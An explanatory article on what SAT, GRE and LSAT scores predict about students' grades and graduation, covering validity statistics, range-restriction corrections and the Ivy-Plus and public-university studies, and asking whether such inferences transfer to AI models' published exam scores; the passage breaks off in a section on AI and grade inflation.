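# What Admissions Test Scores Predict for Students and Whether the Inference Transfers to AI

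## The tests, the forecasts and the question about AI

The SAT, the GRE General Test and the LSAT are standardized tests that colleges, graduate schools and law schools, mainly in the United States, use to help choose whom to admit. Admissions offices want to know how applicants will do over the next several years, more than whether they can find the flaw in a short argument in a minute and a half. They use the scores because students with higher scores have tended to earn higher grades and, less strongly, to finish their degrees.

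AI models can also take these tests, and several developers have published their models' scores since 2023. A reader who learns that a model outscored 90% of applicants may well expect from it what a college would expect from a student with that score. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the scores are informative about students and how far those reasons apply to AI models.

### What the tests contain

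Colleges use the SAT in undergraduate admissions. The test has 98 questions, 54 on reading and writing and 44 on math, and lasts 134 minutes, according to *How the SAT Is Structured* from College Board, the nonprofit that runs it. Most questions are multiple choice. Each section comes in two halves, and the second half is harder or easier depending on how the student did on the first. Section scores run from 200 to 800, so the total runs from 400 to 1600. College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100* (2026) reports that more than 1.95 million students in the high school class of 2026 took the test.

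Colleges disagree about how much the score should matter. The University of California removed the SAT from admissions in 2020. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* that a growing number of the university's professors want the test back and that a new review is due by June 2027. According to The Week's *The SAT at 100* (2026), colleges elsewhere that had dropped the exam as unfair are already bringing it back.

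The GRE General Test is for applicants to graduate programs, including business and law schools. It takes just under two hours. *GRE General Test Structure*, from ETS, which runs the test, lists one 30-minute essay, 27 verbal questions and 27 quantitative questions. The verbal and quantitative parts are adaptive, like the SAT, so a strong first section leads to a harder second one. For the verbal questions, test-takers draw conclusions from a text, identify an author's assumptions and work out the meanings of words in context. The quantitative questions cover only arithmetic, algebra, geometry and data analysis, and ETS's *Test Content and Structure* notes that test-takers have an on-screen calculator. Verbal and Quantitative scores run from 130 to 170, and the essay score (Analytical Writing) runs from 0 to 6 in half points.

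The LSAT, which law schools use in admissions, has four 35-minute multiple-choice sections, three of which are scored. Two are Logical Reasoning sections, where each question follows a short argument, and one is a Reading Comprehension section with long, dense passages. The unscored section tries out new questions. Applicants also write an unscored essay that law schools can read. LawHub's *What's in the LSAT?* justifies the test's content by its similarity to law school work, since law students read cases and statutes closely and analyze arguments. The number of correct answers converts to a scale from 120 to 180. A statistical adjustment called equating accounts for differences between versions of the test, so that a 160 represents the same proficiency on every version. Law schools also see a score band around each result because, as LawHub's *How Is the LSAT Scored?* explains, the same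 person might do slightly better or worse on another day.

### Percentiles, correlations and forecasts

A percentile places a score within a comparison group. On the GRE and the LSAT, it is the percentage of test-takers who scored lower, and on the SAT, it is the percentage who scored the same or lower. The choice of group usually matters more than this difference in definition. An SAT total of 1410 is at the 97th percentile among all US students in the last two years of high school but at the 93rd among students who took the test, according to College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*.

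Neither figure is about grades, which researchers need a few more terms to discuss. A construct is the attribute that a test aims to measure, such as verbal reasoning. Nobody can observe it directly, so test-makers have to infer it from the answers, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct validity" for how well a score supports claims about the construct. A criterion is the later outcome that the test's users want to forecast, such as first-year grades or graduation. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a criterion in a stated population. Scores can forecast a criterion well even while psychologists still disagree about what the test measures.

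Researchers usually measure predictive validity by the correlation between test scores and a later outcome, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that everyone's results fall on a single rising line when score is plotted against outcome, while 0 means that a straight line through the results does not help predict one from the other.

The GRE provides a worked example with real numbers, if one pretends that the Quantitative score is a criterion and tries to forecast it from the Verbal score. ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2025) covers roughly 930,000 people who tested between July 2021 and June 2024. Their Verbal scores averaged 151.21 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 8.31. Their Quantitative scores averaged 157.58 with a standard deviation of 9.89. The correlation between the two was 0.45. From these five numbers one can write down the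 regression line, the straight line that forecasts one score from the other with the smallest average squared error:

predicted Quantitative = 157.58 + 0.54 × (Verbal − 151.21)

The slope of 0.54 is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations (0.45 × 9.89 / 8.31). Someone with a Verbal score of 155 has a forecast Quantitative score of 159.6. A person who scores ten points higher than another on Verbal should, on average, score a little over five points higher on Quantitative.

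The typical error in forecasting a Quantitative score from a Verbal score is the standard deviation of the Quantitative scores multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. That gives 9.89 × √(1 − 0.45²), or about 8.8 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people with a Verbal score of 155 will score between 151 and 168 on Quantitative, a range that covers nearly half the scale. Without the Verbal score, the best forecast for everyone would be the average Quantitative score, and the typical error would be 9.9 points, so using the Verbal score reduces the typical error by about 11 percent.

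Researchers more often quote the variance explained, which is the correlation squared. Here it is 0.20, so the line accounts for a fifth of the variance in Quantitative scores. The 20 percent and the 11 percent describe the same forecast, and neither is impressive. The forecast is still useful to an office that admits a thousand people at a time, because individual errors largely cancel in the average of a large group, but it is a weak basis for confidence about any one person.

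A correlation is also specific to the group and the pair of measures it was calculated from. In the same GRE data, Verbal scores correlate with essay scores at 0.49, but Quantitative scores correlate with them at only 0.04, so a high Quantitative score is almost no help in predicting the essay score among these people.

### GPT-4 takes the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave a new language model's results on a long list of exams written for people, including all three admissions tests, with human percentiles for most of the scores. It also gave results for GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used at the time, for comparison.

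| Test | Scale | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 200–800 | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) |
| SAT Math | 200–800 | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE Verbal | 130–170 | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 130–170 | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE Writing | 0–6 | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| LSAT | 120–180 | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |

OpenAI tested the model itself, without a testing center, using past exams and commercial practice tests. It showed the model some worked examples in a similar format, then had it write an explanation for each multiple-choice question before choosing a letter. Contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the model's writing.

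The scores are therefore estimates of what an official sitting would have produced. For the GRE, OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so 33 right out of 40 became a Quantitative score of 163. According to ETS, the real test also accounts for the difficulty of the sections. The tests were also older editions. The SAT that GPT-4 took had 154 questions, and its GRE had two essays. The LSAT of the time still had a logic games section, which the test's owner dropped in August 2024, according to Magoosh's *LSAT Score Conversion Table*.

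The test questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI searched that data for strings of text from the tests and found matches for 39 percent of the LSAT questions and 35 percent of the GRE Quantitative ones. GPT-4 did better on the remaining questions, which alone would have given it an LSAT score of 169, and OpenAI reported the lower score. The search would have missed reworded questions, so it doesn't rule out leakage, but exact copies don't seem to have raised either score.

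OpenAI used a 2021 list to place GPT-4's GRE Quantitative score of 163 at about the 80th percentile. In ETS's newer table, the same score is at the 60th percentile because the comparison group is different.

Press coverage soon treated the scores as evidence of skills. Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* took the results to show that GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT at subjects like math and verbal comprehension, though it noted that the writing scores had not improved. Other developers followed OpenAI in reporting exam scores. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues that argues against using human tests on AI, cites similar tables in the reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3. Some benchmarks built for language models also reuse human exams. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38 percent drew on human exams or other pre-existing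 sources.

GPT-4's scores are now out of date. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested models on an LSAT from April 2025. The six frontier models answered between 92 and 100 percent of the questions correctly, and one made no errors. Frontier models now score near the top of the scale, which few applicants reach.

### From a score to an expectation

Treating a model like a student in the GRE example means using the line that predicts human test-takers' Quantitative scores from their Verbal scores. GPT-4's Verbal score of 169 gives a Quantitative forecast of 167. It scored 163, well within the typical error. GPT-3.5's Verbal score of 154 gives a forecast of 159, but it scored 147, a shortfall that might occur in about one person in twelve. Two models are too few to show whether the human line fits models. The exercise also predicts one test score from another in the same sitting,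 whereas a college wants to forecast years of work.

Suppose students with a certain score go on to average a B-plus. A reader has to make five assumptions to expect the same of a model with that score.

1. The test-taker belongs to the population studied. Researchers obtain the line that links scores to grades from students who took the test, enrolled and received grades. Using it for next year's applicants assumes that they resemble those students. Using it for a model assumes that the model, too, can count as one more member of the group. Sühr and colleagues stress that test-makers choose and calibrate their questions on a defined human population.

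2. The score reflects the same ability. Two applicants with a 163 on the LSAT may have missed different questions, but a law school takes both scores as signs of about the same skill in reading and reasoning. The assumption extends this to a model with a 163, and its formal version, measurement invariance, is something researchers can check.

3. Untested skills rise with tested ones. A two-hour test samples very little of what a degree requires. The LSAT has no legal research in it, and the GRE has no laboratory work, seminar discussion or thesis. A score can forecast performance in such things only if people who do well on the tested tasks also tend to do well on the others. For a model, the assumption is that its skills hang together in a similar way.

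4. The test-taker will learn during the course. Students sit the test before they know most of what their courses will teach, so a forecast of their grades has their later learning built into it. The score doesn't measure that learning directly: LawHub tells applicants that LSAT scores estimate their proficiency in the skills tested and do not indicate their capacity to learn. For a model one would also have to say what counts as learning. It could mean further training, notes that the model keeps from one session to the next, or simply having the course materials in front of it.

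5. The criterion demands of the test-taker what it demands of students. A first-year average combines exams, papers and problem sets from several courses over many months, and part of it depends on turning up and meeting deadlines. Graduation takes years of this. A forecast made for students applies to a model only if the model's "grade" comes from comparable work under comparable conditions. If someone hands the model the final exam and nothing else, the result may go by the same name as a student's grade while leaving out most of what the student did to earn it.

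## How the link between scores and grades is measured

Researchers measure how well a test predicts grades by comparing the scores students had when they applied with their grades after a year of study. *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention* (Westrick, Marini and colleagues, 2019) did this for students who entered 171 American colleges in fall 2017. College Board had the students' SAT scores and self-reported high school grades, and the colleges supplied first-year grade averages. All three were available for 223,858 students. The researchers calculated the correlation between SAT scores and first-year averages at each college, then averaged the 171 results, weighting each college by its number of students.

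The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, provides law schools with a similar study every year. According to LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026), most schools' results combine data from three entering classes to even out yearly fluctuations. In January 2026, schools received results that included the class that entered in fall 2024.

Researchers calculate the correlation separately for each college because grading standards differ between colleges. Suppose that students average 1400 on the SAT at one college and 1100 at another, and that both colleges give an average grade of B. Within each college, students with higher scores may earn higher grades. But pooling the two colleges would shrink the correlation, because students at the first would seem to do no better than students at the second. The drawback of separate calculations is that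 they compare each student only with classmates, who tend to have similar scores.

### Range restriction

A college has first-year grades only for the applicants who enrolled. These students usually have higher scores than the applicants as a group, and their scores are closer together. Effort, health and luck still vary as much among them as among all applicants, so these factors account for more of the differences in grades, and the correlation between scores and grades falls. Researchers call this range restriction.

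There is a standard correction for the simplest case, in which a college picks students on the test score alone. Selection of that kind removes people with low scores but shouldn't change the slope of the line that forecasts grades from scores, or the scatter of grades around it. Measure both scores and grades in units of the admitted students' standard deviations. The slope is then r, the correlation among admitted students, and the scatter has a variance of 1 − r². Let u be the applicants' standard deviation on the test divided by the admitted students' standard deviation. In the applicant pool, the line accounts for a variance of r²u² and the scatter still adds 1 − r². The correlation among applicants is the standard deviation of the forecast part divided by that of the whole:

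r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.40 and u = 1.5, the numerator is 0.60 and the denominator is √1.20, or about 1.095, so the corrected correlation is about 0.55.

The correction is right only if rejected applicants, whose grades nobody observed, would have earned grades that fell around the same straight line as admitted students' grades, with the same scatter. Oh, Mendoza and Le point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023) that the slope itself needs no correction in this case.

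### Selection on several measures

Most colleges select on earlier grades as well as test scores, which has an odd effect on the data. In an invented pool of ten applicants, each has a test score and earlier grades, both on a ten-point scale. The college admits everyone whose two numbers add up to at least 14.

| Applicant | Test score | Earlier grades | Sum | Admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
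| A | 9 | 6 | 15 | yes |
| B | 8 | 8 | 16 | yes |
| C | 6 | 9 | 15 | yes |
| D | 7 | 7 | 14 | yes |
| E | 5 | 6 | 11 | no |
| F | 7 | 4 | 11 | no |
| G | 4 | 7 | 11 | no |
| H | 5 | 4 | 9 | no |
| I | 3 | 5 | 8 | no |
| J | 2 | 3 | 5 | no |

Test scores and earlier grades correlate at 0.46 among all ten applicants, but at −0.80 among the four who were admitted. Applicants with mediocre test scores got in only if they had excellent grades, and those with mediocre grades got in only if they had excellent scores, so admitted students with higher scores tend to have lower grades.

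The same thing happens at real schools. In LSAC's 2025 study, the correlation between LSAT scores and college grades among enrolled law students averaged −0.05 across schools and was −0.50 at one school. Among the schools' applicants, the estimated correlation averaged +0.25 and was at least +0.13 at every school.

This kind of selection also makes the test's link with later grades look weaker. Suppose first-year grades in the invented college depend only on the sum of the two numbers. The test would then correlate with first-year grades at 0.88 among the applicants but only 0.32 among the four who enrolled. The formula for direct selection would raise the 0.32 only to about 0.5, because it doesn't account for the selection on earlier grades.

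For this reason, LSAC and Westrick and colleagues use a multivariate correction. It takes the equation that predicts first-year grades from all the recorded measures together and assumes its slopes and scatter also hold in the wider pool. It then combines these with the pool's standard deviations and its correlation between test scores and earlier grades to calculate the corrected correlations. This would recover the 0.88 exactly in the invented college, but in a real one it can't fully undo selection on essays, recommendations and interviews, because the calculation has no numbers for them.

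The researcher must also choose which wider pool to use. LSAC uses each school's own applicants. Westrick and colleagues used all the 2017 high school graduates who had taken the SAT. Their total scores had a standard deviation of 195, compared with 163 for the college students in the study.

### Unreliable grades and uneven courses

Grades, the criterion, are also measured with error. Two professors can give the same essay different grades, and a student may have a bad week before a final. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that isn't due to this sort of error, and averaging more observations raises it. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of supermarket cashiers, whose speed had a reliability of 0.80 when measured over one week and 0.95 when averaged over four. Likewise, a first-year grade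 average tends to be more reliable than the grade in a single course.

Unreliable grades lower the correlation because no test can predict random error. To correct for this, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the grades' reliability. If that reliability is 0.80, a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.45. Sackett and colleagues advise making this correction before the one for range restriction, since the reliability figure, like the correlation, normally comes from the selected group. With u = 1.5 as before, correcting for range restriction then raises the 0.45 to 0.60, so the same students can produce a raw correlation of 0.40 and a corrected one of 0.60. Researchers don't usually correct for errors in the test scores, because admissions offices have to use the scores as they are.

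Differences in grading between courses can also distort the measured link. If students with high scores choose courses with tougher grading, their averages will understate how well they did compared with classmates in easier ones. ETS's *Grades and Test Scores*, a study of high school students, identified variation in grading as a major source of the mismatch between grades and scores, and concluded that uncorrected estimates of validity are too low. Researchers can reduce this problem by using grades from courses that everyone takes. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) did this at a public policy master's program, where all students take the same first-semester economics and statistics courses. But most of the grades were a B+ or an A−, which leaves little variation for any test to predict.

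### What a test adds

An admissions office already has an applicant's earlier grades, so it needs to know how much adding the test improves the forecast. This improvement is called incremental validity. Suppose the test and earlier grades each correlate with first-year grades at 0.5. If they are uncorrelated with each other, a forecast from both correlates with first-year grades at 0.71. If they correlate with each other at 0.5, the forecast's correlation is only 0.58, because much of the information in the test scores is already in the earlier grades. In the SAT study, adding the test raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.61, after correction.

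How much a test score adds to a forecast of grades also depends on what else the forecast uses. Gaebler and colleagues had 13,092 applications to the master's program and first-semester grades for the 2,159 people who attended. Instead of using a correction formula, they estimated grades for everyone else from the rest of the application and personal details. College grades alone explained 8 percent of the variance in first-semester grades, and adding the GRE raised this to 31 percent, a gain of 23 percentage points. The gain was 17 points, from 18 to 35 percent, when the forecast also accounted for the strength of the applicant's previous university. It was 11 points, from 24 to 35 percent, when the researchers used language models to extract details from transcripts, résumés, essays and recommendation letters.

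### The dispute over corrections

Corrections nearly always raise the coefficient, so a mistaken one tends to make a test look better than it is. Psychologists also use tests in hiring to predict job performance, and in 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that their field had been overcorrecting for range restriction. They admitted they had done so themselves.

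Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas but dispute the value of u. Roughly 80 percent of hiring studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers test current employees, who were hired some other way, perhaps through an interview. In predictive studies, researchers test applicants and wait to see how they perform. Normally only predictive studies yield the applicants' standard deviation, but reviewers had applied the average u from those studies to the concurrent ones as well. An employer who hires on interviews barely narrows the range of ability scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if the test correlates at 0.5 with whatever the employer used, the standard deviation drops by only about 10 percent, unless the employer hires a tiny share of applicants.

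One of Sackett and colleagues' examples is a 2003 review of European studies by Salgado and colleagues. The review had values of u for 20 of its 120 studies, and they averaged 1.61. Correcting for range restriction and for unreliable measures of performance raised the average correlation between ability tests and job performance from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues' own estimate for ability tests was 0.31, compared with the 0.51 that psychologists had long cited.

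Another mistake is to calculate u from the share of applicants who get an offer, which assumes that colleges choose applicants on test scores alone. At 174 colleges that made offers to 62 percent of applicants on average, this method gives a u of 1.54 for the SAT. The actual average, from the colleges' own records, was 1.2. A raw correlation of 0.40 would become 0.56 with a u of 1.54, but 0.46 with a u of 1.2.

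Oh, Mendoza and Le reply that nobody has shown that range restriction affects concurrent studies less. Older reviews found about the same raw correlations in both kinds of study, which would be unexpected if selection had lowered the correlations in only one kind. Employers may also have hired on a combination of measures that included a similar test. A test that makes up half of such a combination correlates with the whole at 0.71 or more, enough to narrow the range of scores considerably. Where the applicants' standard deviation is missing, Oh and colleagues would take one from national norms and reduce it somewhat, while Sackett and colleagues would make no correction and accept a correlation that is probably too low.

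Others take stronger positions on either side. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls using corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice". Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defend cognitive ability tests for both hiring and admissions.

Sackett and colleagues' case against the hiring figures mostly doesn't apply to admissions tests. They favor a correction when the scores are used to select people and the spread of applicants' scores is known, and schools meet both conditions. They also say they have not yet re-examined forecasts of performance in education and training. But they are very skeptical of using general population norms in place of an applicant pool, and the pool in the SAT study, all test-takers in a graduating class, is closer to a national norm than to any one college's applicants. Correcting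 to that pool raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.51. The simple formula, with the ratio of 1.2 from colleges' own records, would raise it only to 0.38. That formula corrects too little when colleges select on several measures, so the right figure for a typical college's applicants is probably between 0.38 and 0.51.

### What a correlation of 0.5 amounts to

If the correlation between scores and grades is 0.5, scores explain 25 percent of the variance in grades, and the typical error in predicting grades is 13 percent smaller than it would be without the test. The calculation is the same as in the GRE example.

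The same correlation looks stronger when it is expressed as success rates. These rates assume that scores and grades both follow bell curves. If success means grades in the top half, the success rates from the lowest quarter of scores to the highest are 24, 43, 57 and 76 percent. If success means grades in the top quarter, 48 percent of students in the highest quarter of scores succeed, compared with 7 percent in the lowest, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

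Critics of the tests tend to quote the share of variance in grades that scores explain. FairTest, which campaigns against heavy reliance on standardized tests, wrote that the GRE "accounted for a mere 9%" of the differences in first-year grades in one study, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. ETS, which sells the GRE, objects that readers are likely to misinterpret such percentages and recommends comparing success rates. Its study *Understanding What the Numbers Mean* (Bridgeman, Burton and Cline, 2008) found that students in the top quarter of their department on the GRE were three to five times as likely to earn a perfect 4.0 average as those in the bottom quarter. Each side picks the measure that favors its case. Variance is in squared grade points, which makes a moderate correlation seem negligible, while the success ratios leave out the middle half of the students and grow as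 the definition of success gets stricter.

Neither version measures how much a test would improve an entering class. Gaebler and colleagues simulated a program that admits the fifth of applicants with the highest predicted grades. Adding the GRE to a forecast based on college grades and the strength of the previous university nearly doubled the variance explained, but raised the admitted class's average grade only from 3.58 to 3.63. About 87 percent of applicants got the same decision with or without the GRE, and most of the rest were near the cutoff, where applicants are about equally good. When the forecasts and the grades follow bell curves, the gain in the average grade is the standard deviation of grades times the increase in the correlation times a factor that depends on the share admitted. That factor is 1.4 when the program takes 20 percent of applicants and 2.1 when it takes 5 percent,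 so a test raises the average more at a very selective school.

*Predictive validities* (2009) proposes counting wrong decisions instead, and concludes that the GRE often produces more of them than random admission would. That can happen even with a useful test. If 90 percent of applicants would succeed and the program has room for only 20 percent, it must turn away capable people who make up at least 70 percent of applicants, and each of those rejections counts as a wrong decision. A coin toss for each applicant would be wrong only half the time, but it would admit far more people than the program has room for. A lottery for the same number of places would be expected to produce more wrong decisions than any test that correlates positively with success.

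All these figures depend on which group of people is studied. In LSAC's 2025 study, the raw correlation between LSAT scores and first-year grades averaged 0.42, but it was 0.15 at one law school and 0.61 at another. The corrected correlations averaged 0.60 and still ranged from 0.36 to 0.79. Some of the spread is chance, since the smallest school had only 68 students in the data, and some comes from differences in whom the schools admit and how they grade. A validity coefficient describes only the population and criterion used to calculate it, so no single coefficient holds for everyone who might take the LSAT.

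## What SAT scores predict about college grades and graduation

Nationally, SAT scores and high school grades predict first-year college grades about equally well. SAT scores predict who will stay enrolled less well than they predict grades, and whether they are more or less useful than high school grades depends heavily on the college and the outcome. The national figures come from College Board's studies of its own test.

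### Grades from the first year to the fourth

Westrick and colleagues' SAT study of 2017 entrants covered only first-year grades. *SAT® Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2024) followed students who entered 70 colleges in 2018 through their fourth year. The table gives the correlations from both studies, with the figures corrected for range restriction in parentheses.

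| Forecast from | First-year grades, 2017 entrants | First-year grades, 2018 entrants | Average over four years, 2018 entrants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT scores | 0.32 (0.51) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.31 (0.52) |
| High school grades | 0.33 (0.53) | 0.37 (0.57) | 0.35 (0.57) |
| Both | 0.42 (0.61) | 0.43 (0.63) | 0.41 (0.63) |

SAT scores and high school grades overlap only partly, with a raw correlation of 0.27 among the 2017 entrants. Adding the SAT to high school grades raised the explained variance in first-year grades from 11 to 18 percent in the raw data and from 28 to 37 percent after correction. Each section of the test predicts first-year grades nearly as well as both together, with corrected correlations of 0.49 for reading and writing, 0.47 for math and 0.51 for the two combined.

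On a scale where an A is 4.0 and a B is 3.0, students with SAT totals from 800 to 990 averaged 2.50 in their first year, and those with 1400 or more averaged 3.51. The gap was still 0.78 among students who reported an A average in high school. These averages pool all the colleges, so some of the gap may come from differences in grading between colleges.

The SAT's correlation with cumulative grade averages barely changes between the first year and the fourth, and Marini and colleagues conclude that the test predicts both averages essentially equally well. This doesn't show that it predicts grades in senior courses as well as grades in freshman courses, because a four-year average includes first-year grades. The sample also shrank from 111,899 students to 83,795, mostly because students left, and students who leave tend to have low grades. Partly for that reason, the standard deviation of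 the averages fell from 0.79 to 0.47. Among students with an A average in high school, those with SAT totals of 1400 or more were 0.35 grade points ahead of those with 1000 to 1190 after one year, but only 0.22 ahead after four. The correlation barely changed because the gap between high and low scorers shrank by about the same proportion as the overall spread in grades.

All these students took the paper SAT, which the shorter digital test has since replaced. College Board's *SAT Validity*, a list of its research, includes a pilot study in which digital scores predicted college performance as well as paper scores did. In a newer study on the list, international students with higher digital scores tended to earn higher first-year grades at American colleges. As of December 2026, the list had no national study of American students who took the digital test after it came into regular use, so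 the best national figures are still for the paper test.

### Returning for a second year

Westrick and colleagues also checked which students were enrolled at the same college a year later. They had these records for 204,504 students at 156 colleges, and 83 percent had returned. Those who didn't return include students who transferred to another college as well as students who dropped out.

The share of students who returned rose from 72 percent among those with SAT totals of 800 to 990 to 92 percent among those with 1400 or more. But most students in every band returned, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.18 between SAT scores and returning. The correlation with returning is about 0.19 for high school grades and about 0.41 for first-year college grades.

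The contrast between the two outcomes is clearer among students at the same college with the same high school grades. According to statistical models fitted by Westrick and colleagues, a student with a high school average of 3.00 and an SAT total of 1000 has a 57 percent chance of a first-year average of at least 2.5, compared with 82 percent for a student with the same high school average and a total of 1400. Their chances of returning for a second year differ less, at 78 and 84 percent.

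High school grades are a somewhat better predictor than SAT scores of whether students return. Among students with the same SAT score, those with an A+ average in high school are 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to return than those with a B or lower. Among students with the same high school grades, those in the top tenth of SAT scores are 6 to 10 points more likely to return than those in the bottom tenth, even though this comparison is more extreme.

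A bad first year matters far more than SAT scores or high school grades for whether students return. Westrick and colleagues identified students whose first-year averages were at least 1.5 standard deviations below what their scores and high school grades predicted. Only 40 percent of them returned, compared with 87 percent of everyone else.

### The most selective colleges

College Board's national averages don't show the large differences between colleges. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) uses admissions records and transcripts from several of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Its main analysis covers 14,620 students who entered between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020. The Gates, Chan-Zuckerberg, JPB and Overdeck foundations funded the research.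 Three of the four authors had also worked on a 2024 paper about restoring Dartmouth's test requirement.

Friedman and colleagues compared students from the same college and entering year. They adjusted for gender, race, family income, the level of disadvantage at the student's high school, and whether the student was a recruited athlete, a child of an alumnus or the first in the family to go to college. After adjustment, students who scored 1600 on the SAT had first-year GPAs averaging 0.43 points higher than students who scored 1200. That is roughly one standard deviation of first-year grades at these colleges. The researchers give the difference as 0.43 in their introduction and 0.47 in their results, while the fitted slope implies 0.42.

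High school grades predicted little by comparison. Students with a 4.0 in high school earned college GPAs less than 0.1 points higher than students with a 3.2. Friedman and colleagues found that college grades rose four times as much with a one-standard-deviation increase in test scores as with a one-standard-deviation increase in high school grades. Before adjusting for background, test scores explained 19 percent of the variance in first-year college grades, and high school grades explained 5 percent. The two together also explained 19 percent.

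Applicants could withhold their scores in some of these years. Those admitted without submitting scores earned about the same first-year grades as students with scores just under 1300.

The study also tests for differential prediction, which occurs when students with the same score earn different grades, on average, depending on their group. Disadvantaged students did not earn better college grades than other students with the same score, as they would have if the SAT understated their preparation. At an SAT total of 1400, students from disadvantaged high schools were 0.03 grade points behind, too small a gap to distinguish from zero. First-generation students were 0.07 behind, and students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups were 0.11 behind.

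The estimates may understate what the test predicts, since students who got into these colleges with a 1200 probably had other strengths that help with college work. The study covers only first-year grades. Friedman told The College Fix that these were the only grades the colleges could supply in comparable form, and that later grades within individual colleges show the same broad pattern.

### Graduation at broader-access colleges

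At a large urban public university system, however, high school grades predicted graduation better than SAT scores did. Education Research Report's *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (2026) summarizes a study of students who entered between 2010 and 2019. A one-standard-deviation difference in high school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as the same difference in SAT scores. This ratio doesn't show how strong either predictor is, and even high school grades may leave most of the differences in graduation unexplained. When the researchers forecast outcomes for students who entered from 2020 to 2024, leaving out test scores made the forecasts only slightly less accurate.

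Friedman and colleagues report that Allensworth and Clark (2020) found a similar pattern among graduates of Chicago's public schools. High school grades predicted college graduation within six years much more strongly than did scores on the ACT, the SAT's main rival. The ACT's contribution was only marginally distinguishable from zero.

College Board's own study of degree completion is more favorable to the test. It reports that SAT scores help predict who will finish a bachelor's degree in four years, even among students with the same high school grades. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because SAT scores can improve a prediction and still add much less than high school grades do, and finishing in four years is a stricter standard than finishing in six.

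### Why the studies disagree

Part of the answer is that students at selective colleges nearly all have excellent high school grades. We can check this with College Board's study of 2018 entrants, in which Marini and colleagues reported results separately for colleges that admitted less than half their applicants ("more selective" here) and for the rest. This table shows the raw correlations with first-year college grades.

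| Colleges | Spread (SD) of high school grades | Spread (SD) of SAT totals | Correlation, high school grades | Correlation, SAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private, less selective | 0.50 | 156 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Public, less selective | 0.50 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Private, more selective | 0.37 | 137 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Public, more selective | 0.35 | 130 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Students at more selective colleges have more similar high school grades, and those grades correlate much less with college grades. Their SAT scores are less tightly bunched, and the correlation with college grades is only slightly lower than at other colleges. After correction for range restriction, the correlation for high school grades is nearly the same in all four groups, between 0.56 and 0.59. So high school grades seem to predict less well at selective colleges mainly because the students' grades are so similar.

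That still leaves the SAT only about level with high school grades at the more selective colleges, far from its four-to-one advantage at the Ivy-Plus colleges. The Ivy-Plus colleges are more selective than most colleges in this group, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation has pushed the high school grades of more Ivy-Plus students up against the 4.0 ceiling. Grading standards also differ between high schools. When Friedman and colleagues compared only students from the same high school, the slope for high school grades rose by more than half, and the advantage of test scores fell from about four to one to a little over two to one.

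The choice of outcome also matters. At colleges that admit under a quarter of applicants, Westrick and colleagues found that 94 percent of students whose first-year grades were roughly as predicted or better returned for a second year, as did 83 percent of those whose grades fell far short. So few students leave these colleges that there is little variation for any predictor to explain, and a study of them has to use grades. At colleges that admit more than three quarters of applicants, the figures were 82 and 28 percent. Whether a student finishes at these colleges depends much more on passing courses year after year. High school grades partly measure the same thing over four earlier years, including attendance, which a test taken on a single day does not measure.

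A 2020 report from the University of California president's office found that test scores and high school grades each improved predictions of first-year college grades. Another University of California study, Geiser and Santelices (2007), looked beyond the first year and found that high school grades were a better predictor than test scores. Friedman and colleagues cite both studies.

Differences in the students and outcomes studied probably explain most of the conflict, but it's hard to tell how much each contributes because the studies differ in both. The Ivy-Plus result is about first-year grades at colleges where nearly everyone stays, while the public-system result is about graduation in a system that many students leave. A fair test would use the same statistical model to predict both outcomes at both kinds of college.

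### Grades since ChatGPT

The students in College Board's two studies of grades had finished, or had reached the end of their fourth year, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. College grades may have changed since then. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examined 507,076 grades from 319 courses that ran every fall from 2018 to 2025 at a large, selective public university in Texas.

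He first measured how much of each course's work AI could do. A language model read the course's syllabus from fall 2022, which the university had published before ChatGPT came out, and listed the tasks it required of students. Chirikov then calculated the share that involved writing or coding, which averaged 24 percent. Finally, he compared how grades changed in courses with high and low shares, using this equation:

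share of A grades = course's usual level + level for that year + β × (share of writing and coding tasks, counted only from 2023 on)

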